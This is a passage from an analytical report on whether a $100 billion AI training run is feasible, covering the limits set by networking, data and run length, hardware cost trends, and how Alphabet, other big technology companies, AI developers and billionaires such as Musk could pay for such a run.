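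### Communication between sites

A developer who cannot get 15.7 gigawatts in one place could divide the run among several sites. Training already splits each batch of data among groups of chips. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups combine their results before starting the next batch. Groups at separate sites can do the same if they can exchange results quickly enough.

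The distance between data centres would add only a short delay to each batch. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting the main American data centres. A signal would take about 55 milliseconds to travel around it, and combining the results would take two trips, adding about a tenth of a second to each batch.

Moving data between the sites is harder. Under a common rule for balancing model size against training data, a run of 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with about 33 trillion weights. With batches of 60 million tokens (fragments of words), the size people believe OpenAI used for GPT-4, the run would have to finish a batch about every two seconds for nine months. A leading network switch of 2024 carried 51.2 terabits a second, so exchanging the changes to the weights through one switch would take about ten seconds. Six switches on each link would cut this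 to under two seconds, which is fast enough if the sites keep calculating while they exchange data. Epoch AI thought 8 to 32 switches per link were achievable and expected each switch to become much faster by 2030.

Developers have since trained more models across multiple clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. Those clusters may have been close together, so these examples are weaker evidence that a training run can span a continent.

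Chips within a site also have to wait for one another. A model processes data through its layers in order, and the chips have to share results after each step, so a larger model takes longer to process a batch. Bigger batches help, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would limit training runs to a size somewhere above 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 20 times the size of the amortised $100 billion run.

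### Training data

The rule that gives 33 trillion weights also requires about 20 tokens of data per weight, or 660 trillion tokens. A three-month run on the $100 billion cluster would need about 160 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 contained about 15 trillion.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, much of it poor in quality. *AI Forecasting* summarises a study by Pablo Villalobos, Jaime Sevilla and others that found about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. By these estimates, there is enough text for the run on the $100 billion cluster but not for the amortised run.

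Images and video could make up the difference. The internet holds about ten trillion images and a similar number of seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, they add roughly 400 trillion tokens. But there is little evidence on whether they would improve a model's reasoning as much as the same amount of text, and estimates of an image's worth range from 2 to 290 tokens.

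Developers can also have models write new training data, which works best in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI calculated that generating enough good data for a run could take about as much computation as the run itself, so half of a $100 billion budget might go to producing the data. The move towards reinforcement learning has made the shortage of text less important, since a model can learn from its own attempts, but developers need many problems with answers they can check reliably.

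### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer short of chips could train for longer, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that a run of more than 14 to 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and algorithms.

A developer who has to finish a training run by a certain date gets more time for computation by starting earlier, but has to use older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* each year, the best length for the run is 1/ln(*g*) years. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and chips by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in those rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

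The amortised $100 billion run would therefore need between 10 and 23 gigawatts, with a best estimate of about 16. The limit is less strict than those on power and chips, because a developer can add new chips during a run and may be able to adopt some better methods.

Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in training compute. The largest language models' training times have increased by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. If this trend continues, runs will reach the best length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers can maintain the same growth only by adding chips faster.

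### What $100 billion would buy in 2030 and 2040

Since 2023, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year, after adjusting for inflation. If that rate continued, $100 billion would buy about five times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026, and about 266 times as much in 2040.

Buildings, electricity and other running costs, however, make up about a third of the $8.5 billion a year, and they depend on how much power the chips use. Computation per watt grew more slowly between 2010 and 2024, by a factor of 1.28 a year. The table applies different rates to the amortised run, always at a cost of $100 billion in 2026 dollars.

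| Yearly improvement | 2026 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times for the whole cost | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 1.49 times for servers and networking, 1.28 for the rest | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 1.35 times for the whole cost | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^29 FLOP | 8.8 × 10^30 FLOP |

With the two separate rates, buildings and power would account for about 80% of the cost of a run by 2040. This estimate may understate improvements in efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten months, so computation per watt at the largest sites has recently grown by about 40% a year.

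In all three cases, $100 billion buys much more computation in 2040 than the 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP that Cotra expected. It would first buy that amount between about 2034 and 2036, and by 2040 the same computation would cost $7 billion to $30 billion. So if chips keep improving at these rates, a developer could match the computation she forecast without ever spending $100 billion on a run.

The rate of 1.49 comes from less than four years of data, which include the jump that came with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measured progress would have been almost zero if the data had ended just before Blackwell, and very rapid if they had begun then. Part of the improvement in chips also comes from less precise arithmetic. Developers cannot keep reducing precision for long, because a number stored in 8 bits cannot be shortened much further.

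Memory could slow the improvement too. It now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, so faster processors alone do less to lower the price of a complete chip. If memory stays scarce, its makers can charge more, and chip designers may keep some of the gains as profit. Using the older estimate of 1.35 times a year instead of 1.49 would make little difference to a plan for 2030, but over fourteen years it would give only a quarter as much computation.

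## 2019 to 2026: whether Google and other companies could pay

Cotra based her $100 billion figure on what a large technology company could raise from its cash and credit. Alphabet, Google's parent, is a good test case because it trains leading models, designs its own chips and publishes quarterly accounts. It could easily buy $100 billion of hardware, but using up $100 billion of computing on one run would be much harder, and paying for the research that normally goes with such a run would be harder still.

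### Alphabet's accounts

At the end of 2019, Alphabet had more than $100 billion in cash and, by Cotra's rule of thumb, a market value of close to $1 trillion. Its total assets were $276 billion, according to Finspry's *Alphabet Balance Sheet Analysis*. The 2026 figures below for the half-year to June come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Those for the end of September come from two press reports on its results, IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) and ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). Auditors have not checked the 2026 figures.

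| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities | over $100 billion (end of 2019) | $265.1 billion (end of September) |
| Total assets | $276 billion (end of 2019) | $922 billion (end of June) |
| Market value | close to $1 trillion (end of 2019) | about $3.5 trillion (end of October) |
| Long-term debt | $21.6 billion (September 2025) | $125.1 billion (end of September) |
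| Operating cash flow | $63.9 billion (first half of 2025) | $84.9 billion (first half) |
| Capex | $39.6 billion (first half of 2025) | $80.6 billion (first half) |

Alphabet's operating cash flow rose by a third in a year, while its capex doubled. It plans capex of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. That is about twice the $97 billion that the large cloud companies in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* together spent in 2020.

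Alphabet's cash grew anyway because the company borrowed money and sold shares. In the first half of 2026 it borrowed $56.2 billion, sold $30.5 billion of ordinary shares and sold $19.1 billion of preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion of the ordinary shares. One of Alphabet's bonds is not due until 2126. From July to September it raised another $41 billion, bringing the nine-month total to about $147 billion. It also stopped buying back its shares, on which it had spent $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

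When Cotra wrote that a company could raise $100 billion or more for AI, she had no example to cite. Alphabet has now raised that much in less than a year, and says it will use part of the money for AI infrastructure. But this doesn't show that anyone would lend $100 billion for a single training run, because Alphabet's investors were backing a company with operating income of about $160 billion a year and would get their money back even if a particular model failed.

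Alphabet's long-term debt is still less than 4% of its market value, well below the 10% to 50% that Cotra thought a company could borrow. But it also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations at the end of September, according to company figures quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Together with the debt, these equal about 35% of its market value, which is inside Cotra's range. Unlike ordinary debt, these commitments bring Alphabet chips, buildings and energy in return, but they still limit how much more it can safely promise to pay.

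### Buying the hardware

Alphabet already spends $100 billion on capex about every six months. In the third quarter, roughly 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. That is close to the 63%/37% split in Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt site, so six months of capex would buy something like the 2.6-gigawatt cluster described earlier. The cash Alphabet held at the end of September would pay for two more such clusters.

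Alphabet's equipment is spread across several places and shared among Search, YouTube, cloud customers and research. The company does not publish how much each uses. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing across the industry probably goes to something other than frontier AI. But Alphabet seems to give frontier AI development priority for its chips over its own products and cloud customers, according to the summary of its July earnings call in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

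A three-month training run on a $100 billion cluster would use up less than $6 billion of the cluster's value. Alphabet's operations bring in that much cash in about two weeks at their 2026 rate.

### Using up $100 billion in one run

A nine-month run with an amortised cost of $100 billion would need about 15.7 gigawatts of equipment, which would cost $600 billion to build. In June 2026, all of Alphabet's property and equipment, including offices and unfinished data centres, had a book value of $321 billion. Alphabet therefore could not have done the run on its own machines, even if it had stopped using them for anything else.

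Alphabet's depreciation, the amount by which it writes down all its equipment as it ages, was $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $27 billion a year. A $100 billion training run would cost nearly four times that annual amount. The comparison is rough because the run's cost also includes electricity and a return on the money invested, but these can't account for most of the gap.

This barrier may not last long. ServerNews mentions capital spending by Alphabet of more than $300 billion in 2027, though it notes that the company has not named a sum. At that rate, the book value of Alphabet's property and equipment would pass $600 billion in the second half of 2027.

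Alphabet could survive spending $100 billion on a run that earned nothing. Its operations generated about $127 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, or $170 billion at a yearly rate, so the run would use up about seven months of cash flow. Taking most of Alphabet's machines away from its other business for nine months would probably do more harm. Google Cloud has $561 billion of signed contracts that it has yet to fulfil, and expects to deliver more than 55% of that within two years. Alphabet would break many of those contracts and cripple its own products, so it would need to add capacity for the run to what it already uses.

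### Paying for the research around it

A $100 billion run would be hardest to pay for if it took only the usual share of R&D compute. If research costs five to ten times as much as the final run, the range that seemed most likely for a leading developer, the whole budget would be $500 billion to $1 trillion. Alphabet's total revenue is running at about $476 billion a year.

Alphabet's current spending allows a much smaller run. The company reported R&D expenses of $35.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $70 billion a year. If all of that went to AI computing and the final training run took a tenth to a fifth of it, the run would cost $7 billion to $14 billion. The real limit must be considerably lower, because R&D expenses also cover pay and projects such as self-driving cars.

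Cotra's method gives a higher estimate of what Alphabet could pay, because it counts money the company could raise once. Alphabet has $265 billion in cash and securities, and 10% to 50% of its market value adds $350 billion to $1.75 trillion, for a total of $615 billion to about $2 trillion. That covers the cheaper research budget across the whole range and the more expensive one across most of it, but only if Alphabet uses none of the money for suppliers it has already promised to pay.

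It also could not find enough computing to buy. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt for a year, a budget of $500 billion to $1 trillion would pay for 59 to 118 gigawatts, but the world has roughly 36 gigawatts of AI capacity. Nobody can carry out a $100 billion run at today's prices and keep today's ratio of experiments to final runs. To do it in the next few years, a company would have to put far more of its research computing into the run. If it devoted half, the budget would fall to $200 billion, which Alphabet could raise, but the company would have to commit to one design with much less testing than developers now consider necessary.

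### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

The other three big spenders could also buy a $100 billion cluster, since each plans capex of well over $100 billion in 2026. Whether they can keep increasing capex depends on free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex. Once free cash flow turns negative, a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth trends to three years of accounts from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing. Their combined capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the start date of the cash-flow trend moved the crossing between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delayed it by a quarter.

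The companies' combined capex overtook their operating cash flow when expected. The Reuters analysis *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) found that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (CryptoPotato, 2026) gives third-quarter capex of $230 billion and operating cash flow of $199 billion, citing Binance Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange. The source is weak, but its figures are consistent with the Reuters totals. Subtracting them from those totals leaves a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half of the year, so the companies as a group went into deficit in the third quarter.

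Epoch AI got the date right, although capex and operating cash flow both grew faster than its trends. Capex doubled from a year earlier, and operating cash flow rose 29%. Its dates for individual companies were less accurate. The table compares them with capex plans collected by Fitzgerald and free cash flow figures from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese financial news report.

| Company | Capex plan for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | When Epoch AI expected capex to overtake cash flow |
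|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet's free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter, three quarters earlier than the trend implied. Meta's turned negative a year earlier than the trend implied. A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the third quarter and built up an inventory of chips to sell, but even without the fine it would have spent about $4 billion more than it took in.

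Amazon's finances are the most stretched. Its capex in the quarter was almost 80% higher than its operating cash flow, and it raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Microsoft has the most room to spend, with $677 billion of signed business contracts still to fulfil, but it spent less than planned partly because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Unlike the other three, Meta does not run a large cloud business, and it earns its return on AI mostly by selling better advertising. It has also moved some building costs to partners, and will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, then lease them from 2028 and 2029.

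The five companies paid for part of the boom by cutting share buybacks 83%, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026. They can't make that cut again, so further growth in spending has to be funded by higher earnings or outside money. FactSet (2026) reported in July that the companies were turning to debt, share sales and large leases. Binance Research counted about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds issued in 2026 by mid-October, around 90% more than in all of 2025.

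Predictions that spending would soon level off have been inaccurate so far. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's chart now show about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth until 2030. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P Global expects six large companies to have negative combined free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029.

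### How OpenAI and Anthropic pay

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older, profitable business to draw on. They use revenue from their models and money from investors, and they rent most of their hardware. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, had passed $25 billion by February 2026, and the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year. Neither figure comes from audited accounts. Epoch AI estimated from disclosed power capacity that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, more than half of what a $100 billion cluster would contain.

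Some of the investors' money comes from the same technology companies that sell the computing. Alphabet, which owns part of Anthropic, spent $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies in the first half of 2026, nearly ten times as much as a year earlier. It has also promised to invest $20 billion more in one private company, which its filing does not name, if that company meets certain targets by 2030.

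Long contracts let a developer use hardware that others have paid for. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. In an August 2026 study, Epoch AI found that other companies had borrowed nearly $50 billion to finance the plan.

To finance the chips, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay them. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, with around $24 billion scheduled for release by summer 2027, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have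 the machines sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first. Some investors were still willing to take the risk of Anthropic failing, but for a small part of the total and at a considerably higher interest rate.

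The owners of five data-centre projects borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A company called Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders to one of the projects, Lake Mariner, still get 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

If Anthropic's lease repays the whole $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest, it costs roughly $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when investors began putting the deal together, so the lenders were betting on growth. By May 2026, annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, and the yearly cost was about a sixth of that.

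Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case supports this for projects of tens of billions of dollars, but an amortised $100 billion run needs hardware costing twelve times as much. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first in a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers by the end of 2028. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, that would cost about $760 billion. That much hardware would be enough for the run if one developer got most of it, but so far only one deal in the programme has been completed.

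Unlike Epoch AI, The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. It notes that data centres could need almost $7 trillion by 2030 if demand grows as McKinsey forecasts. Its article introduces a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which buy chips to rent them out. Both views may be right, because such companies have weaker credit than Google or Broadcom. A developer backed by a strong supplier can borrow cheaply, while others find capital scarce.

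### Whether the financing is circular

Critics of these deals argue that the industry is partly paying itself. A supplier invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier, and both then report growth that may not reflect demand from anyone else.

Alphabet has several such links with Anthropic. It owns part of the company, supplies the TPUs and guarantees the rent on the data centres. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded $99 billion of gains on its holdings, which include Anthropic and SpaceX. Those gains were more than twice its operating income for the quarter, but they brought in no cash, and in the third quarter it recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on such investments.

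The revenue is real despite these links, but if Anthropic could no longer pay, Alphabet would take several losses at once. Its stake in Anthropic would lose value, its chip and cloud sales would fall, and lenders would call on its guarantees. Guarantees and similar contracts for all the projects Alphabet supports could cost it up to $51.4 billion, and it has agreed to provide about $24 billion more. It would get something back, since it could take over the leases and use the buildings itself, but in a general slump it might not need them. Alphabet now lists among its risks that it could end up with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

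The other part of the objection is that customers may never spend enough to justify the investment. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates that direct AI revenue covers about 15% of AI capex. It cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who calculated that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure and earns $50 billion to $100 billion. The 15% figure makes the shortfall look too large because it compares one year's revenue with one year's capex, and servers last about six years and buildings longer. But revenue also has to pay for electricity, staff and research, so the shortfall can't be dismissed as an accounting effect.

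Defenders of the spending reply that revenue has grown about as fast as the cost of computing. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic. Its compute spending grows about fourfold a year, while its annualised revenue rose more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. In 2025 its costs were about twice its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, less than its annualised revenue of $47 billion in May. With OpenAI's $25 billion in February, the two companies' annualised revenue totals about $72 billion, near the middle of Cahn's range for the whole industry.

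Growth at the cloud companies is weaker evidence than Anthropic's growth, because some of the cloud revenue comes from AI developers who are spending their investors' money. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Amazon's cloud business 39%, so only Google's kept pace with the doubling of capex. ServerNews quotes an analyst, Thomas Monteiro, who thinks Alphabet earns more from selling AI capacity to its rivals than from using it. Settling the dispute would require knowing how much money comes from people and businesses outside the industry, as most of Anthropic's revenue probably does.

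Most of the spending has also not yet reduced profits. Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on capex in the first half of 2026 but charged only $13.6 billion of depreciation against its income. The rest will reduce its profits over the coming years, whether or not revenue keeps rising.

### Why a company would spend it on one run

A company that can afford a $100 billion training run still needs a reason to pay for it. Buying $100 billion of hardware is less risky than using up that much on one run, because the company has several chances to earn the money back. If Alphabet trained a model on a $100 billion cluster for three months and the model was disappointing, it would have used up about $6 billion of the cluster's value. It could still use the cluster for Search, cloud customers or another training run. If a single run used up the full $100 billion and the model was disappointing, Alphabet would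 lose nearly all of the money.

Suppose success would add $1 trillion to the company's value, a little under a third of what Alphabet is worth. Risking $6 billion pays off on average if the chance of success is above 0.6%, while risking $100 billion requires a chance above 10%. A cautious company would want better odds than 10%, since a failure at that scale would also make it harder to raise money for another try.

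The gain would have to come quickly, because competitors could catch up. If a model kept its lead for only a year, it would have to bring in $100 billion of extra profit in that year. Google Cloud's operating income from all its services is running at about $44 billion a year. Cotra had in mind a model that could automate a large part of human work, which could earn far more.

Hardware is safer only while someone wants to use it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how ordering too much erodes a developer's margins and ordering too little sends customers to competitors. In a Machine Heart article on the same dilemma, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, repeats Amodei's warning that idle capacity can bankrupt a company. A developer that overestimates its research needs can earn money from the spare chips by using them to serve customers. It loses that protection if demand for AI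 falls everywhere, because other owners will also be trying to rent out their chips.

While demand is high, a long training run also costs a company the rent its chips could have earned, which the amortised figure leaves out. Alphabet said on its July call that it was renting outside capacity at high short-term cost to satisfy large customers. For a company in that position, every month of training means giving up revenue or renting even more capacity.

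Shareholders may object before any of these costs become unaffordable. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, reducing its market value by more than $500 billion, over five times the cost of a $100 billion training run. The fall had other causes besides spending, including weak advertising revenue and lower profit than expected. But Meta's shares also fell after its results, and Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that investors seem to be growing wary of spending on data centres.

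The least risky way to reach a $100 billion run is to build the hardware for paying customers and use part of it for training. If a $100 billion run used a quarter of a company's computing for nine months, the company's data centres would have cost about $2.4 trillion at today's prices. If it used a tenth, they would have cost about $6 trillion. By Fitzgerald's count, all capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta over their histories comes to a little over $2 trillion combined.

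## Whether a wealthy individual or a government could pay

Scott Alexander guessed that a few billionaires might be able to pay for a $100 billion training run by 2040. At least 14 people already have a net worth above that, but most of them would have to sell over half of what they own to raise the money. The same sum is about a third of 1% of American GDP, so the United States government could raise it much more easily.

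### Fortunes above $100 billion

Forbes counted 20 people worth at least $100 billion in March 2026, five more than a year earlier, and Forbes Croatia's *Klub od 100 milijardi dolara* (2026) puts their combined wealth at $3.8 trillion. By 1 December the ten richest people, all American, had a combined $2.8 trillion and at least $150 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). In the same ranking, the 13th and 14th richest people had $138 billion and $133 billion, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026).

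Most of these fortunes consist of shares in one or two companies. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, is the richest, with $890 billion, nearly all of it in shares of those two companies. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) gives his holding in SpaceX as 5.57 billion shares. A share cost about $150 on 20 October, according to onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026), so the holding was worth about $835 billion. That leaves only about $55 billion for his large stake in Tesla, so Forbes probably counted fewer of the SpaceX shares or used a lower price.

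Fortunes like these can halve in the years it takes to build the data centres for a very large run. Larry Ellison of Oracle briefly had more than $400 billion in September 2025, but had $190 billion in March 2026 and $150 billion in December. Jensen Huang lost $44 billion in November, when Nvidia's shares fell 25%. Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion after SpaceX listed its shares in June, but was back to about $896 billion by early December, according to the Bloomberg figures in *Global billionaire count reaches record high on AI boom, stock floats* (2026).

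### Turning shares into cash

Selling a large number of shares pushes their price down. SpaceX offered 555.6 million new shares at $135 each, worth $75 billion. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) calls this the largest initial public offering in American history. An owner who wanted $100 billion in cash would have to sell considerably more than that. Buyers would expect a discount, and some would suspect that the owner knew something they didn't. Selling over several years would lower the price less but delay the training run.

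Tax takes another part. Americans pay up to 23.8% in federal tax on gains from long-held shares, and a founder's shares cost almost nothing to begin with, so nearly the whole price is a gain. If the sale also lowers the average price by 10%, which is only a guess, then

cash raised = value of shares before the sale × 0.9 × (1 − 0.238)

and $100 billion in cash requires shares worth about $146 billion.

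| Person | Fortune, 1 December 2026 | Main holdings | Part of the fortune to sell for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $890 billion | SpaceX, Tesla | 16% |
| Jeff Bezos | $377 billion | Amazon | 39% |
| Larry Page | $244 billion | Alphabet | 60% |
| Sergey Brin | $225 billion | Alphabet | 65% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $218 billion | Meta | 67% |
| Michael Dell | $194 billion | Dell Technologies | 75% |
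| Larry Ellison | $150 billion | Oracle | 97% |

A founder who sells shares can also lose control of the company, though this matters less for Musk. SpaceX expected him to hold 82.4% of the votes after its listing (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Of that, 81.1 percentage points come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and the other 1.3 from ordinary Class A shares. If his 5.57 billion shares include both classes, about 770 million of them are Class A, worth roughly $115 billion at October's price. He could sell all of those and still have 81% of the votes. Amazon has only one class of share, so Bezos would lose votes in proportion to what he sold.

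An owner can avoid the tax and the loss of votes by borrowing against the shares. Lenders protect themselves by lending only a small part of what the shares are worth. When Musk arranged a loan of $6.25 billion in 2022, he had to pledge $31.25 billion of Tesla stock, according to Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Win a Much-needed Respite*. At that ratio, a $100 billion loan would require $500 billion of shares, which only Musk has. If the price falls, the lender can demand more shares or sell the ones it holds, and selling them pushes the price down further.

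### The purchase of Twitter

Musk arranged that loan to help buy the social network Twitter. The purchase is the best precedent for one person raising tens of billions of dollars quickly. The Express Tribune reported that he lined up $46.5 billion in April 2022 for the roughly $44 billion deal. He then changed the financing plan twice.

| Source of money | 21 April | Early May | 25 May |
|---|---|---|---|
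| Cash from Musk and other investors | $21 billion | $27.25 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Loan against Musk's Tesla shares | $12.5 billion | $6.25 billion | none |
| Other bank debt | $13 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |

The loan against Tesla shares had alarmed some of Tesla's investors. By early May, Musk had sold more than $8.5 billion of his Tesla stock for the deal, according to Fortune (2022). He also raised $7.14 billion from others, including Ellison, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the investment firm Sequoia. This money let him reduce the loan, WSVN reported. The Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal kept his $1.89 billion stake in Twitter instead of taking cash. Later in May, Musk committed another $6.25 billion and dropped the loan, Fortune (2022) reported.

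That left Musk to find roughly $24 billion to $26 billion himself. Forbes had put his fortune at $219 billion that spring, so this was 11% or 12% of it. The same share of his fortune today would be about $100 billion.

Musk could probably raise $100 billion for a training run. But the money he raised in 2022 was to buy Twitter, a company with customers and revenue. His fellow investors received shares in the company, and the banks had a business to lend against. People who paid for a training run directly would own only the model, and if it failed they would have nothing to sell.

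Rich people sometimes spend fortunes without expecting a return. Warren Buffett has promised to donate 99% of his wealth, and Forbes estimates that he has given away about $68 billion so far. That is one of the largest sums any living person has given, but it would pay for only about two thirds of a $100 billion run and leave nothing for the research, which could bring the project's total cost to between $500 billion and $1 trillion.

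### Who paid for Colossus

Musk controls some of the world's largest AI data centres, but he did not pay for most of them himself. His AI company, xAI, built the first Colossus cluster in Memphis and then began Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre now operating. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $10 billion in mid-2025, half of which was debt. Tesla later invested $2 billion, which became nearly 19 million SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). It is unclear how much of his own money Musk added.

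SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, but SpaceX's older businesses had no surplus to pay for Colossus. According to *SpaceX Files Its S-1*, the AI business, which includes the former Twitter, lost $1.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capex, so it needed about $14 billion. SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, earned $7.2 billion on the same measure and spent $4.2 billion on capex, but the rocket business used up the remaining $3 billion. The money for new data centres therefore had to come from savings, lenders or investors.

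The merger did give xAI a share of the money from SpaceX's stock market listing. The $75 billion offering was almost six times the AI business's capex in 2025. From July to September, AI accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capex (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*).

Customers now pay for part of it too. SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the quarter, mostly from renting computing to other developers. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Some of the rented capacity is in Colossus 2, so part of the cluster now serves rivals of Musk's model, Grok.

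SpaceX expects to have about 3 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026 and to add another 10 in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). If all 13 gigawatts powered computing equipment, and SpaceX used that equipment for nothing else, it could complete a training run with an amortised cost of $100 billion in about 11 months. Hargreaves Lansdown calls adding 10 gigawatts in a year "a massive ask" and thinks SpaceX will have to raise more cash within six months. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the expansion would cost $380 billion, more than 40% of Musk's fortune.

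### Directing a company's money

Having a company pay is much cheaper for a founder. Mark Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta, but special shares give him a majority of the votes. Meta plans capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, close to two thirds of his fortune. He could not spend that much of his own money every year, but as chief executive he can direct Meta to do it.

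Other shareholders also bear most of the risk. If Meta spent $100 billion on a failed run and its market value fell by the same amount, Zuckerberg's shares would lose about $13 billion and everyone else's about $87 billion. If the run succeeded, he would get only 13% of the gain as an investor, but he would still control the model.

Voting control does not let a founder spend a company's money however they like. Directors have a legal duty to the company and its other shareholders, who can sue if a founder uses its money for a private purpose. Musk faces a related limit on a possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla. Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports that he favours the merger but has to stay out of the discussions because he runs both companies. Special committees will decide whether to go ahead, and shareholders would have to approve a deal. A training run with a plausible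 commercial purpose should meet much less resistance, so a founder who controls a large technology company is a more likely source of $100 billion than a billionaire acting alone.

### What Manhattan and Apollo cost

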